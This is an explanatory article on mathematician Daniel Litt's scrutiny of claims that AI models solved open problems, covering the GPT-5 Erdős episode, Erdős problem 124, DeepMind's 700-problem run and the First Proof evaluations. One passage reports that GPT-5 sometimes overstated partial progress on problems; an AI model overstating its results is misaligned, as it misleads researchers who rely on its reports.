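# Daniel Litt on claims that AI has solved open mathematical problems

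## The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems

Daniel Litt is a professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto who works on algebraic geometry and number theory. He also publicly checks claims that AI models have solved open mathematical problems, mostly on the social network X. He was born in 1988, received his doctorate in 2015, and has tested language models on mathematics since July 2020. In February 2025 he judged that OpenAI's o3-mini-high had become useful for research. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, introduced him in an interview as "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic", and he can be both at once. In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, he called the recent progress amazing in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) reprinted,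 but pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

Three months later, staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. All ten solutions had already been published.

### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering a cash prize that might be $10, or thousands for a problem he thought hard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the English mathematician Thomas Bloom found it difficult to keep track of which questions had been answered. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it on a website, using ChatGPT to write the code. An Erdős problem now usually means one of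 the more than a thousand questions on that list. Some are central to number theory or combinatorics, and others are remarks that Erdős may never have thought about again. Bloom hoped that modern methods would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems.

Each problem's page gives its status, roughly "open" or "solved". "Open" means that Bloom knows of no paper that solves the problem, but one may well exist, because Erdős's questions and the answers to them are scattered across many sources. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the site, some only because someone had found an old proof.

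The label "open" has led people to spend time on problems that were already solved. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked on problem 490 for a while as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found a 1976 solution with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". He tells the story in a chapter written with Mark Sellke for *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues. Sawhney and Sellke use "open" to mean only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it.

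### From "literature search" to "previously unsolved"

The episode began one evening in October 2025, when Sawhney was browsing the site and stopped at problem 339. The problem concerns a set A of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most r members of A. (The square numbers are an example, with r = 4.) The question is whether the integers that are sums of exactly r different members of A must make up a non-vanishing share of all integers. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney thought the question looked too approachable to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which returned a reference. He then contacted Sellke, who was on leave from academia and working at OpenAI.

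On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had just solved problem 339 by realizing that the problem had been solved twenty years earlier. The wording was a joke, and the full sentence made clear that the model had not proved anything new.

Sellke's post followed on 17 October. He wrote that he and Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries and found solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", along with "significant partial progress" on eleven more. This is accurate, but the post no longer said explicitly that the solutions were old, and a mathematician who had proved ten theorems would also write "found solutions". Only the phrase "listed as" still hinted at the difference, and only to readers who knew how Bloom lists problems.

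Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then repeated the news in a post he later deleted. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the post said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven others, and that they had "all been open for decades". Weil's post turned a claim about how a website labelled the problems into a false claim about the mathematics. It also left out Sellke's "we" and the thousands of queries, which made it seem that GPT-5 had done the work by itself.

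Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, and that he personally had been unaware of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, misquoted him as saying "misinterpretation", which shifts the fault from the person making the claim to the people reading it. Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing.

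Bubeck had also posted a claim that Friday, and he deleted it the next day. Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that it reached 100,000 people, and he quotes the long explanation Bubeck published afterwards. Bubeck wrote that his posts had caused "unnecessary confusion", that he had been excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge, and that the line about problem 339 had been "tongue-in-cheek". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of OpenAI, did not believe him. Zvi, in *AI #139*, a weekly newsletter on AI, held that the announcement could have been clearer but was technically correct, and said he had understood it properly at the time. That defence works for Sellke's sentence but not for Weil's, because a problem with a published solution is not "previously unsolved", however few people have read the paper.

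Some critics also exaggerated. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". GPT-5 had supplied citations, but people left them out when they publicized the results. Sawhney and Sellke report that the citations were generally accurate and that they saw no invented ones, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

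### How the searches worked, and what they found

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of its page, and told it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. The instructions weren't tailored to individual problems. OpenAI's internal tools sent many queries in parallel, and GPT-5 also filtered the answers. This setup resembles what AI companies call a scaffold, which is software that runs a model many times, checks its output and feeds it back for another attempt. About 683 problems were labeled open at the time, and GPT-5 found full solutions to ten of them, so the label was out of date for at least one problem in seventy.

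The solution to Problem 1043 was in print for decades without anybody noticing. Erdős and his co-authors posed the problem in 1958, in a paper that contained fifteen others. It concerns a polynomial f in one complex variable with leading coefficient 1, and the region of the plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1. They asked whether there must be a straight line on which the region's shadow (its perpendicular projection) has length at most 2. If f(z) = zⁿ, the region is a disc of radius 1 and every shadow has length exactly 2, so it is natural to guess that such a line always exists.

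The answer is no. In 1961 the mathematician Pommerenke approximated a five-armed star by a region of the required kind and obtained shadows longer than 2.386 in every direction. This figure can be checked with school trigonometry. Polynomial regions of this kind can approximate a star with five equal arms when each arm has length 4^(1/5), or about 1.3195. The star has the same shadows as the regular pentagon through its tips, and the shortest of these is 1.3195 × (1 + cos 36°), or about 2.387.

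Pommerenke stated all this in one sentence between two theorems. The same paper openly solves several of the other problems from 1958, but someone reading only its theorems would miss this solution, as did the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews. The star itself comes from an earlier paper that Pommerenke wrote in German in 1959. GPT-5 found the sentence, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

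Other solutions were hard to find because they used different vocabulary. Problem 515 asks about certain integrals of entire functions (functions that are smooth on the whole complex plane). A 1984 paper settles it by proving a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor the question. For problem 750, GPT-5 found only a partial result, and had to add a step to the published work. Erdős wanted a certain graph in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found provides a graph in which nearly all of any m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group, so the larger group satisfies Erdős's condition. The deduction is easy, but a search engine would not have made it. It also fits what Litt told Epoch AI about models in his own field. When asked to prove a statement in algebraic geometry, he said,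 they mostly look for it, or for something very close, in the literature, and perhaps take one or two steps of reasoning beyond that.

The November account is more careful than the October posts. It lists partial progress on ten problems instead of eleven, because the model had only corrected a misprint in the statement of the eleventh, problem 1041. It also reports that GPT-5 did contribute a new idea to problem 848, which was settled by combining that idea with earlier suggestions from commenters on Bloom's site. Sawhney and Sellke claim only part of the credit for that proof.

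### The same mistake after October

People who knew about the October mistake still repeated it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, who had been working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof of problem 333 to Bloom's site. He believed it was the first time a language model had "fully autonomously" resolved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. (In these discussions, "autonomously" means without mathematical ideas or hints from a person.) Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In a reply quoted by Quanta Magazine, Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search and called the experience "gut-wrenching".

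Physics World describes Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, as the usual tool for verifying AI-generated proofs. Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but finding out whether somebody published the same theorem in 1977 takes a literature search.

The problem is less obvious when a model's answer looks like a new proof but repeats an old result. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe such a case in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. They asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant argument for one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the half that GPT-5 had supplied. Unlike in October, when the model named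 its sources and people left them out, it gave no source here until a fresh query to GPT-5 Pro, asking what it knew about the question, found Alon's paper.

### What a literature search is worth

No comment by Litt on the October posts has been found. The views that follow come from his Epoch AI interview, published in January 2026, and from remarks he made in February 2026. In February, without singling out the October claim, he told Scientific American that certain corners of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result so far.

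In the interview, Litt grants that models now beat Google and Google Scholar at finding papers, at least for some tasks, but he doubts that this changes much. When the interviewer suggested a productivity gain of about 2%, Litt said he would be sceptical of anything above a percent or two. He has asked older mathematicians what difference Google made to them, and the general view was that it helped but that the effect is hard to see. He thinks the main bottleneck in research is having good ideas, not finding papers, and says most people have a couple of good ideas a year.

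The figure is a guess. Litt says that he does not know how to measure whether mathematics has sped up at all, and that citation counts are a very bad proxy.

Sawhney and Sellke see a larger value in using GPT-5 to search the literature. Someone looking for a known result normally follows long chains of references or tries to guess what another field calls it. With GPT-5, they can paste in the statement instead. Searches that find nothing are also useful, as soft evidence that no solution is in print, and Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, began posting them to the site. The Decoder reports that Tao thinks the most immediate use of AI in mathematics is to speed up tedious work like this, rather than to solve the hardest open problems.

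These positions are closer than they sound, because a mathematician can find the tool excellent every time and still end up near Litt's estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also writing in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, describes asking GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. It answered in 22 seconds with a proof that used a lemma he had never heard of, which he estimates saved him between one and three hours. Litt's lower figure of one percent is 20 hours in a working year of 2,000, so reaching it would take between seven and twenty such occasions.

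The harder objection to Litt is that finding the right paper is sometimes how a mathematician gets the idea. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that once or twice a model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Litt's own experience supports both sides. He met one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024 with an ingredient that did not exist until 2023, so a search could not have led him to the solution before then. But the main idea of one of his favourite papers had been available for years in an answer to a question he had asked on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians, and he told Epoch AI that he was kicking himself.

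## How Litt judges the announcement of a single new proof

On 30 November 2025, six weeks after the OpenAI posts, mathematicians began discussing a new proof rather than one found in an old paper. Aristotle, an AI system made by the startup Harmonic, had solved Erdős problem 124, and Lean had checked every step. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. He also said the problem had turned out to be very easy, and he doubted that many people had seriously thought about it.

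A literature search cannot settle how much such a result is worth. In his Epoch AI interview, Litt keeps returning to a few questions about that: whether the proof is correct, how hard people had already tried to solve the problem, whether the proof contains an idea that others can use, whether he would be excited if a person had written it, and how many other problems the model tried.

### The cost of finding out whether a proof is correct

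Litt thinks wrong proofs now take longer to recognize than they used to. His example is the Hodge conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain topological features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces also defined by polynomials. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Litt says cranks used to leave it alone because they could not write anything comprehensible about it, but now they can with a language model.

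In the summer of 2025, Litt publicly identified several worthless papers on the conjecture that had appeared on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before review. In *Various and Sundry*, a post on his physics and mathematics blog, Woit (2025) pointed to four from a single month and noted that arXiv had done nothing about them two weeks after Litt's warning. A commenter on the blog had complained about a batch of AI-written papers in category theory, and arXiv moved them to its "general mathematics" section. The person responsible for those papers then started posting in other areas.

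In September and October, Litt counted 12 or 13 papers in algebraic geometry with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract, and all but one were nonsense. Perhaps six authors were repeat offenders. He infers from the papers' style that a model wrote them, but he cannot prove it. Dismissing such a paper used to take him about ten seconds and now takes a few minutes. The worst one had a reasonable, interesting introduction, and he had to read to the middle before he reached statements that made no sense.

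These are small numbers from one area of mathematics, and a famous conjecture attracts more cranks than most, so nobody can infer from them what share of AI proofs are wrong. They do give an idea of how long checking takes. An expert might need three minutes instead of ten seconds to find the error in a bad paper, and a reader from another field may never find it. Litt worries more about a graduate student who gets stuck on one key step and fills the gap with nonsense from a model. Such a paper could be 99% correct and have no value. Referees already have more papers than they can read carefully, though he hopes that models will also help with checking.

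For problem 124, Lean removed most of this work, but somebody still had to check that the statement typed into Lean was the one Erdős meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, raised this within an hour in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. He also pointed out that Lean could not yet express much of mathematics. For example, Lean's main library did not define either of the two quantities equated by the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem.

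### Erdős problem 124

The problem is about digits. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, because 4 = 3 + 1, and 5 is written 12. Although 5 contains a digit 2, it is the sum of 4 and 1, which both use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. Every whole number is a sum of two such numbers, because you can write it in base 3 and split each 2 into 1 + 1.

Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum a₁ + … + aᵣ, where each aᵢ uses only the digits 0 and 1 in a different base dᵢ. He required the bases to be whole numbers 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For example, 37 = 13 + 17 + 7, where 13 is 111 in base 3, 17 is 101 in base 4 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

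Bases 3 and 4 alone do not qualify. Among the numbers below 243, the largest written with only the digits 0 and 1 is 121 in base 3 and 85 in base 4. These add up to 206, so no number from 207 to 242 can be written as such a sum.

A proof for bases that qualify fits in a paragraph. Put the powers 1, d, d², … of every base d into one list, in increasing order. By an old rule called Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of different entries on the list if each entry is at most 1 more than the total of all the entries before it. Let x be the next entry. For each base d, the list so far contains 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹ for some m with dᵐ ≥ x. These add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total over all the bases is at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the total, as the criterion requires.

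In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996) had asked a stronger question. They wanted to know whether, for every whole number k, all sufficiently large integers are still sums of the remaining powers after the powers below dᵏ are removed for each base d. The bases must now have no common factor, because if they were all multiples of 3, for example, every sum would be too. The short argument fails because without the small powers the running total can fall short of x − 1, so Brown's criterion no longer applies.

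Aristotle proved the easier version. Bloom explained in the Lean discussion that Erdős had posed it alone, in two fairly obscure collections of problems from 1997. Bloom suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős may have had the 1996 question in mind and copied it wrongly. He thought it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument. He also suspected that the easier version had once been a competition problem, so it might have been in Aristotle's training data. Tao similarly said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three places where he stated the problem, and that without it the answer follows from Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed until the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

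The harder 1996 version stayed open. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a collection of conjectures written in Lean, credited Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version and named no solver for the 1996 one. No proof of the 1996 version has turned up since, but AI systems have solved many other Erdős problems, so its status could have changed.

### How much effort the problem had resisted

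Problem 124 had indeed been open for thirty years, but that was weak evidence that it was hard. Bloom said that he had put it on the site and moved on without trying it. Litt calls a problem attention-bottlenecked when it is unsolved mainly because few people have spent time on it, and he thinks this describes a great deal of mathematics. Mathematicians specialize so narrowly that for many questions perhaps ten people know what the words mean, so a question can stay open without being hard.

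Litt tried to use citations to estimate how much attention problem 124 had received. The 1996 paper had 14, which he considered few for a mathematics paper of that age. His interviewer, Greg Burnham, objected that 14 is not nothing. Litt agreed that plenty of papers from 1996 have none, but said that many of the 14 were probably not about this question, since the paper contains several. The count is also for the harder version of the problem, so it is at best an upper limit on interest in the version Aristotle solved. A high count can also mislead, since many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making any progress towards proving it.

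Litt also doesn't much like measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. A professional mathematician might take longer over an olympiad problem than a good contestant, because the contestant is trained for it and knows that a short solution exists. He would rather ask experts to say that a problem is hard before anyone solves it. He is willing to vouch for one problem about M23, a finite group with 10,200,960 elements. The question is whether some polynomial with rational coefficients has M23 as the group of symmetries of its roots. People have tried and failed to answer it, and he would be very excited to see it solved, by humans or by AI. Yet he also believes it would be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its roughly $200 million a year for mathematics on it. So even a hard problem can be short of attention, and being short of attention is a matter of degree.

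It is uncertain how many easy problems remain unsolved. In the interview, Litt saw mild evidence that there are not so many. If mathematicians were bad at spotting easy solutions, he argued, somebody would occasionally stumble on a very short proof of a well-known conjecture, and this rarely happens. James Hanson, writing in the Lean discussion, was less confident about what people have overlooked, recalling that computers changed how people open a game of Go after players had missed better strategies for thousands of years. Litt's argument has since become weaker, because an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. In Bain Capital Ventures' video interview *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, Litt explains the counterexample and discusses how many easy problems may remain.

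### New ideas, sources and sinks

Litt told Epoch AI that he would be very excited by a technique for which he could find no real precursor in the literature. He admits that this is hard to define, because a new technique may be a hundred old ones put together, and there is a continuum between applying a known method and inventing one. He suggests waiting five years and counting the new results that use the idea. His example is the proof of the Kakeya conjecture over finite fields, which is very short but introduced the polynomial method, which mathematicians have since used for many other things. The proof for problem 124 is also short, but it applies a criterion that mathematicians already had, so a proof's length is a poor guide to whether its technique is new.

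He holds his own work to the same standard. He and Aaron Landesman solved a problem that had been open for 40 years, but the solution turned out not to be that interesting, so they did not publish it in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the leading journal.

A result can matter for reasons other than its method, and Litt distinguishes sources from sinks. A source is a problem whose solution lets you deduce other interesting things. A sink is a problem whose solution has no particular consequences, but people cannot solve it until they have understood something, so solving it tests their understanding. He thinks many well-known conjectures are sinks.

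One of his examples goes back to Euler, who conjectured that it takes at least k different kth powers to add up to another kth power. In 1966 a computer search found that four fifth powers are enough: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A plain search was out of reach for fourth powers, so Noam Elkies had to work out where to look before a 1988 computer could find three fourth powers that add up to another. Hardly anything follows from the numbers he found, so the achievement was in knowing where to search.

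This makes sinks awkward as tests of AI. If a model reaches the right answer by a route that needs no understanding, the test has failed. Litt notes that for many constructions, the best known example comes from someone who ran a naive search on a laptop over a weekend. A model that improves on such an example has tried one approach to a problem people had barely worked on. The improvement has some value, but it is hard to know what it proves about the model.

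Litt also cares about the difference because he sees his own job as understanding things, and a theorem as a way to check that he has. "AI can't understand something for me," he said. By that standard, a proof that no person has understood has not yet served its main purpose, unless the problem was a source, in which case people can use the answer straight away.

### The August 2025 claim about gradient descent

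Bubeck had claimed earlier, in August 2025, that GPT-5 Pro could prove new and interesting mathematics. Litt does not seem to have commented on that claim, but it is a good case to apply his questions to because people had worked on the same problem at almost the same time.

Gradient descent is the standard way to find the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill. The length of each step is the slope multiplied by a fixed number η, the step size. Suppose that f is convex (bowl-shaped) and that its slope changes at a rate of at most L. The question was which step sizes guarantee that a plot of f's value after each step is also convex, meaning that no step lowers f by more than the one before it.

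For the simplest bowl-shaped function, f(x) = Lx²/2, every step multiplies the value by (1 − ηL)², and the plot is convex whatever the step size η. For other functions, convexity can depend on η. The first version of a paper on this question proved that the plot is always convex if η is at most 1/L, and that it can fail to be if η is above 1.75/L. Bubeck gave this version to GPT-5 Pro, which proved that the plot is always convex for η up to 1.5/L, closing two-thirds of the gap. But the human researchers had already posted a second version, which closed the whole gap by proving convexity up to 1.75/L.

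Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works in this area, judged that an experienced PhD student could have found GPT-5's proof in a few hours, because specialists knew which inequality to start from and the rest was mostly calculation. He was still impressed that the model found the proof with about half a minute of human input.

The proof was correct and differed from the published one, but the problem was only months old and the method was familiar. The authors would probably have been glad to get the same argument from a student between their two versions, but the second version contained a stronger result. The choice of subject may also have made the model look more capable than it would in other fields. Litt told Epoch AI that he would not be surprised if people in optimization got more out of these systems than he does, because he has the impression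 that OpenAI employs experts in the field who have helped train them. He also says that models are better than he is at proving inequalities.

### Does this move the goalposts?

One could object that no AI result would ever meet Litt's standards. A problem is considered open and important until a proof appears, and then somebody notices that nobody had tried very hard or that the method was old. Litt agrees that there is "a huge temptation to move goalposts", and that judging difficulty after the fact encourages this. He says that when a model solves a problem, we learn partly that the model is capable and partly that the problem was easy, but mathematicians prefer to acknowledge only that the problem was easy.

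Litt's remedy is to imagine that a person wrote the proof. People have told him about solutions like the recent AI ones, and his reaction was "Oh, that's cool," which is also his reaction to the AI versions. Imagining a human author does not make the proof of problem 124 much more valuable, but it stops anyone from discounting the proof because of who or what found it.

Burnham asked Litt whether a model's solving an open problem by sheer labour, without a new idea, tells us anything about what it will be able to do next. Litt answered that the proof counts if the problem had received real attention. "The ability to grind is a valuable skill as a mathematician," he said. He mentioned the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof relies on a computer to work through a huge number of cases, and he thinks that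 people who dismiss it for that reason are wrong. Some of the great mathematicians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were great calculators, and an eighth-grader with a pocket calculator can now do much of what they did.

The complaint has some merit against the question about new ideas, because someone who has to judge an announcement this week can't wait five years. It has less merit against the standards as a whole, since AI results can meet them. Gowers applied the same test as Litt when OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals*.

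### How many other problems the model tried

A correct proof of a respectable problem can still mislead if it is the only result reported. At the time of the interview, Litt expected that models allowed something like a million attempts could already settle some mildly interesting conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and cared about. If a company makes many attempts and announces one success, its claim about the theorem is true, but readers can't tell how often the model fails. For example, a model that can solve only one listed problem in a hundred would still produce about seven solutions to announce if it were run on 700 of them.

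He remembered one OpenAI paper that did report how many problems had been tried. It covered about ten open problems from the proceedings of a conference, one of which was solved. He did not think this was good evidence that mathematics was speeding up, but at least readers could see that the rest went unsolved. He said some laboratories are doing real science and others are mainly doing public relations.

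Nobody in the Lean discussion supplied such a figure for Aristotle. Within two days it had solved a second Erdős problem, number 481, and one participant asked why Harmonic did not run it on the whole collection. Bloom expected that people were already doing so, at a few hours per problem, and that the system would produce nothing new on almost all of the problems. Joseph Myers, another participant, proposed testing a system on every conjecture in a public Lean collection as it stood on a given date, and reporting the failures along with the successes.

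## What he draws from tests on whole lists of problems

On 2 December 2025, two days after mathematicians began discussing problem 124, Google DeepMind started a test much like the one Myers had proposed. Over eight days it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. It later published the number of failures as well as the successes.

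In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Readers of an announcement usually don't know how many attempts failed, how much mathematicians steered the model, or how much of the argument was already in print. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". In his 2026 slides, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, Litt also lists "bad incentives" and unclear autonomy as reasons capabilities are hard to evaluate.

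### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how 700 problems led to a handful of new results. Aletheia includes a checker that discards proposed answers that look wrong, which left 212. Mathematicians on the team, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, filtered these quickly and passed 27 to a smaller group of experts. In the final count, 12 of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct.

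Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a different reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. Many technical terms have two valid meanings, and nobody had specified for Aletheia which one Bloom's site uses. Erdős himself had misstated problem 75 in a paper, and Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version.

For five of the 13, Aletheia had found a published solution. One of these was problem 333, which Barreto, also an author of the study, announced as newly solved that Christmas. For three more, Aletheia worked out a solution that the team later found in print. One of the three, problem 397, was a variant of a question from the 2012 contest that selects China's olympiad team. The other five answers seemed new, but only two settled a whole problem. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as they searched the literature and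 consulted outside experts. This search took them longer than checking the proofs.

Five in 700 is about 0.7%. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were graduate exercises for anyone who knew the literature. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. In his slides, Litt similarly attributes AI's work on Erdős problems to a "vast increase in available semi-expert attention".

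The percentage is hard to interpret because the problems vary so much in difficulty. A model could double its score by solving five more problems that nobody had tried. Learning more requires choosing problems whose difficulty is better known.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this with ten questions from their own unpublished research, which they released on 5 February 2026. They had proved the answer to each in about five pages or fewer, but had not put the proofs online. They posted the proofs in encrypted form and unlocked them on 13 February, so people had about a week to try the questions. Most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps towards a larger theorem, and many would not merit a paper of their own.

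Problem 6 gives an idea of the level. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Suppose you assign a number to each point, square the difference between the numbers at the two ends of every link, and add up the squares. A set S of points is ε-light if the links inside S contribute at most a fraction ε of this total, whatever numbers you choose. The problem is to decide whether there is a fixed c > 0 such that every graph with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points, for every ε between 0 and 1. If every point is linked to every other, the ε-light sets are the single points and the sets with at most εn points. So the question is whether the largest ε-light set in any other graph with n points can be much smaller than in this one.

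Under First Proof's strict standard of autonomy, a person could not supply "any mathematical idea or content" or help the model isolate the core of the problem. The proof also had to meet the usual standards of rigour and citation. Abouzaid and colleagues did not call the exercise a benchmark, because ten questions are too few and they had set no marking scheme. Before choosing the ten, they tried roughly 20 questions on public models and found that the best models struggled with many of them when given one attempt.

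Litt expected AI to solve two or three of the ten problems and thought four or five plausible. After the deadline, he counted six to eight solved across all the attempts.

According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. OpenAI first thought the model's answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary. It still thought the answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI was training the model during the same week, and staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several answers.

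One prompt suggested the method for problem 6. Even if the method came from the model's own earlier work, a person had to recognize that it was worth pursuing, and this is the kind of help First Proof excluded. OpenAI admitted that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

Google DeepMind's solutions are easier to assess, because Feng, Jung and colleagues published the prompts and outputs in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026). They pasted in the questions unchanged and never replied to the model. Two versions of Aletheia each offered solutions to problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and none for the other four. The team emailed these solutions to First Proof's authors 52 minutes before the deadline.

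A majority of the experts they consulted judged that Aletheia had solved all six. The experts disagreed only on problem 8, where five of seven accepted the proof and the other two found no error but thought one step too sketchy. The team could still improve the score in one way, by choosing the better of the two versions' answers to each problem. Without that choice, one version would have scored four and the other five, including the disputed problem 8. Some of the experts had links to Google, and Litt is among the people the paper thanks for help.

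Together, the two companies' lists cover eight problems, all except 1 and 3. Excluding problem 8, which is disputed, and problem 6, which involved a hint, leaves six, in the same range as Litt's count.

Another of Litt's reservations was that problems 1, 9 and 10 had existing literature behind them, although First Proof was meant to separate solving a problem from finding the answer. Problems 9 and 10 were the first two that OpenAI's model solved, and both versions of Aletheia solved them too. Literature was not always enough, since neither company listed problem 1 among its likely solutions. The format also leaves out much of research, because First Proof supplied the statements to be proved. In his February essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Litt wrote that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving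 them".

Litt nevertheless concluded that he had underrated the models, and even a strict count supports him. Excluding problems 9 and 10 as well leaves problems 2, 4, 5 and 7, which is still more than the two or three he had expected. Problem 7 was also more substantial than a minor lemma, since a 2023 book had listed it as an open problem.

### The later rounds of First Proof

For the second round, the organizers ran the tests themselves and allowed no human input once a system had started. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four systems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer passed with no more than minor revisions. The whole set cost $117 to run with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $3,186 with ProofCouncil, a scaffold that mainly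 calls the same model.

The third round took place in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than in the previous round. For each of the ten problems, at least one system found a correct solution. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36. The organizers also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer.

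*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores. MerLean, an academic scaffold, solved four. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and left five unanswered. Humanize, which uses Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none.

The gain of two problems is only a rough measure of progress, because the problems and the marking changed between rounds. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with eight in the second round and about five in the first. Still, Litt had expected two or three solutions from everyone's attempts combined, and eight months later one model solved seven in a single supervised run.

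### Epoch AI's 68 open conjectures

Every First Proof problem already had a short human solution. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom wanted to know how models would do on important problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, who had criticized people for treating his whole website as a benchmark, selected 68 conjectures covering 65 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. This resembles Litt's test of imagining a human author, but Bloom applied it before the models had tried the problems, so nobody can decide afterwards that a solution matters less.

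Bloom admits that his choice was biased towards his favourite topics. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples at random from conjectures that mathematicians have stated.

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. This makes the marking reliable, but a model gets no credit for a correct argument that it fails to formalize.

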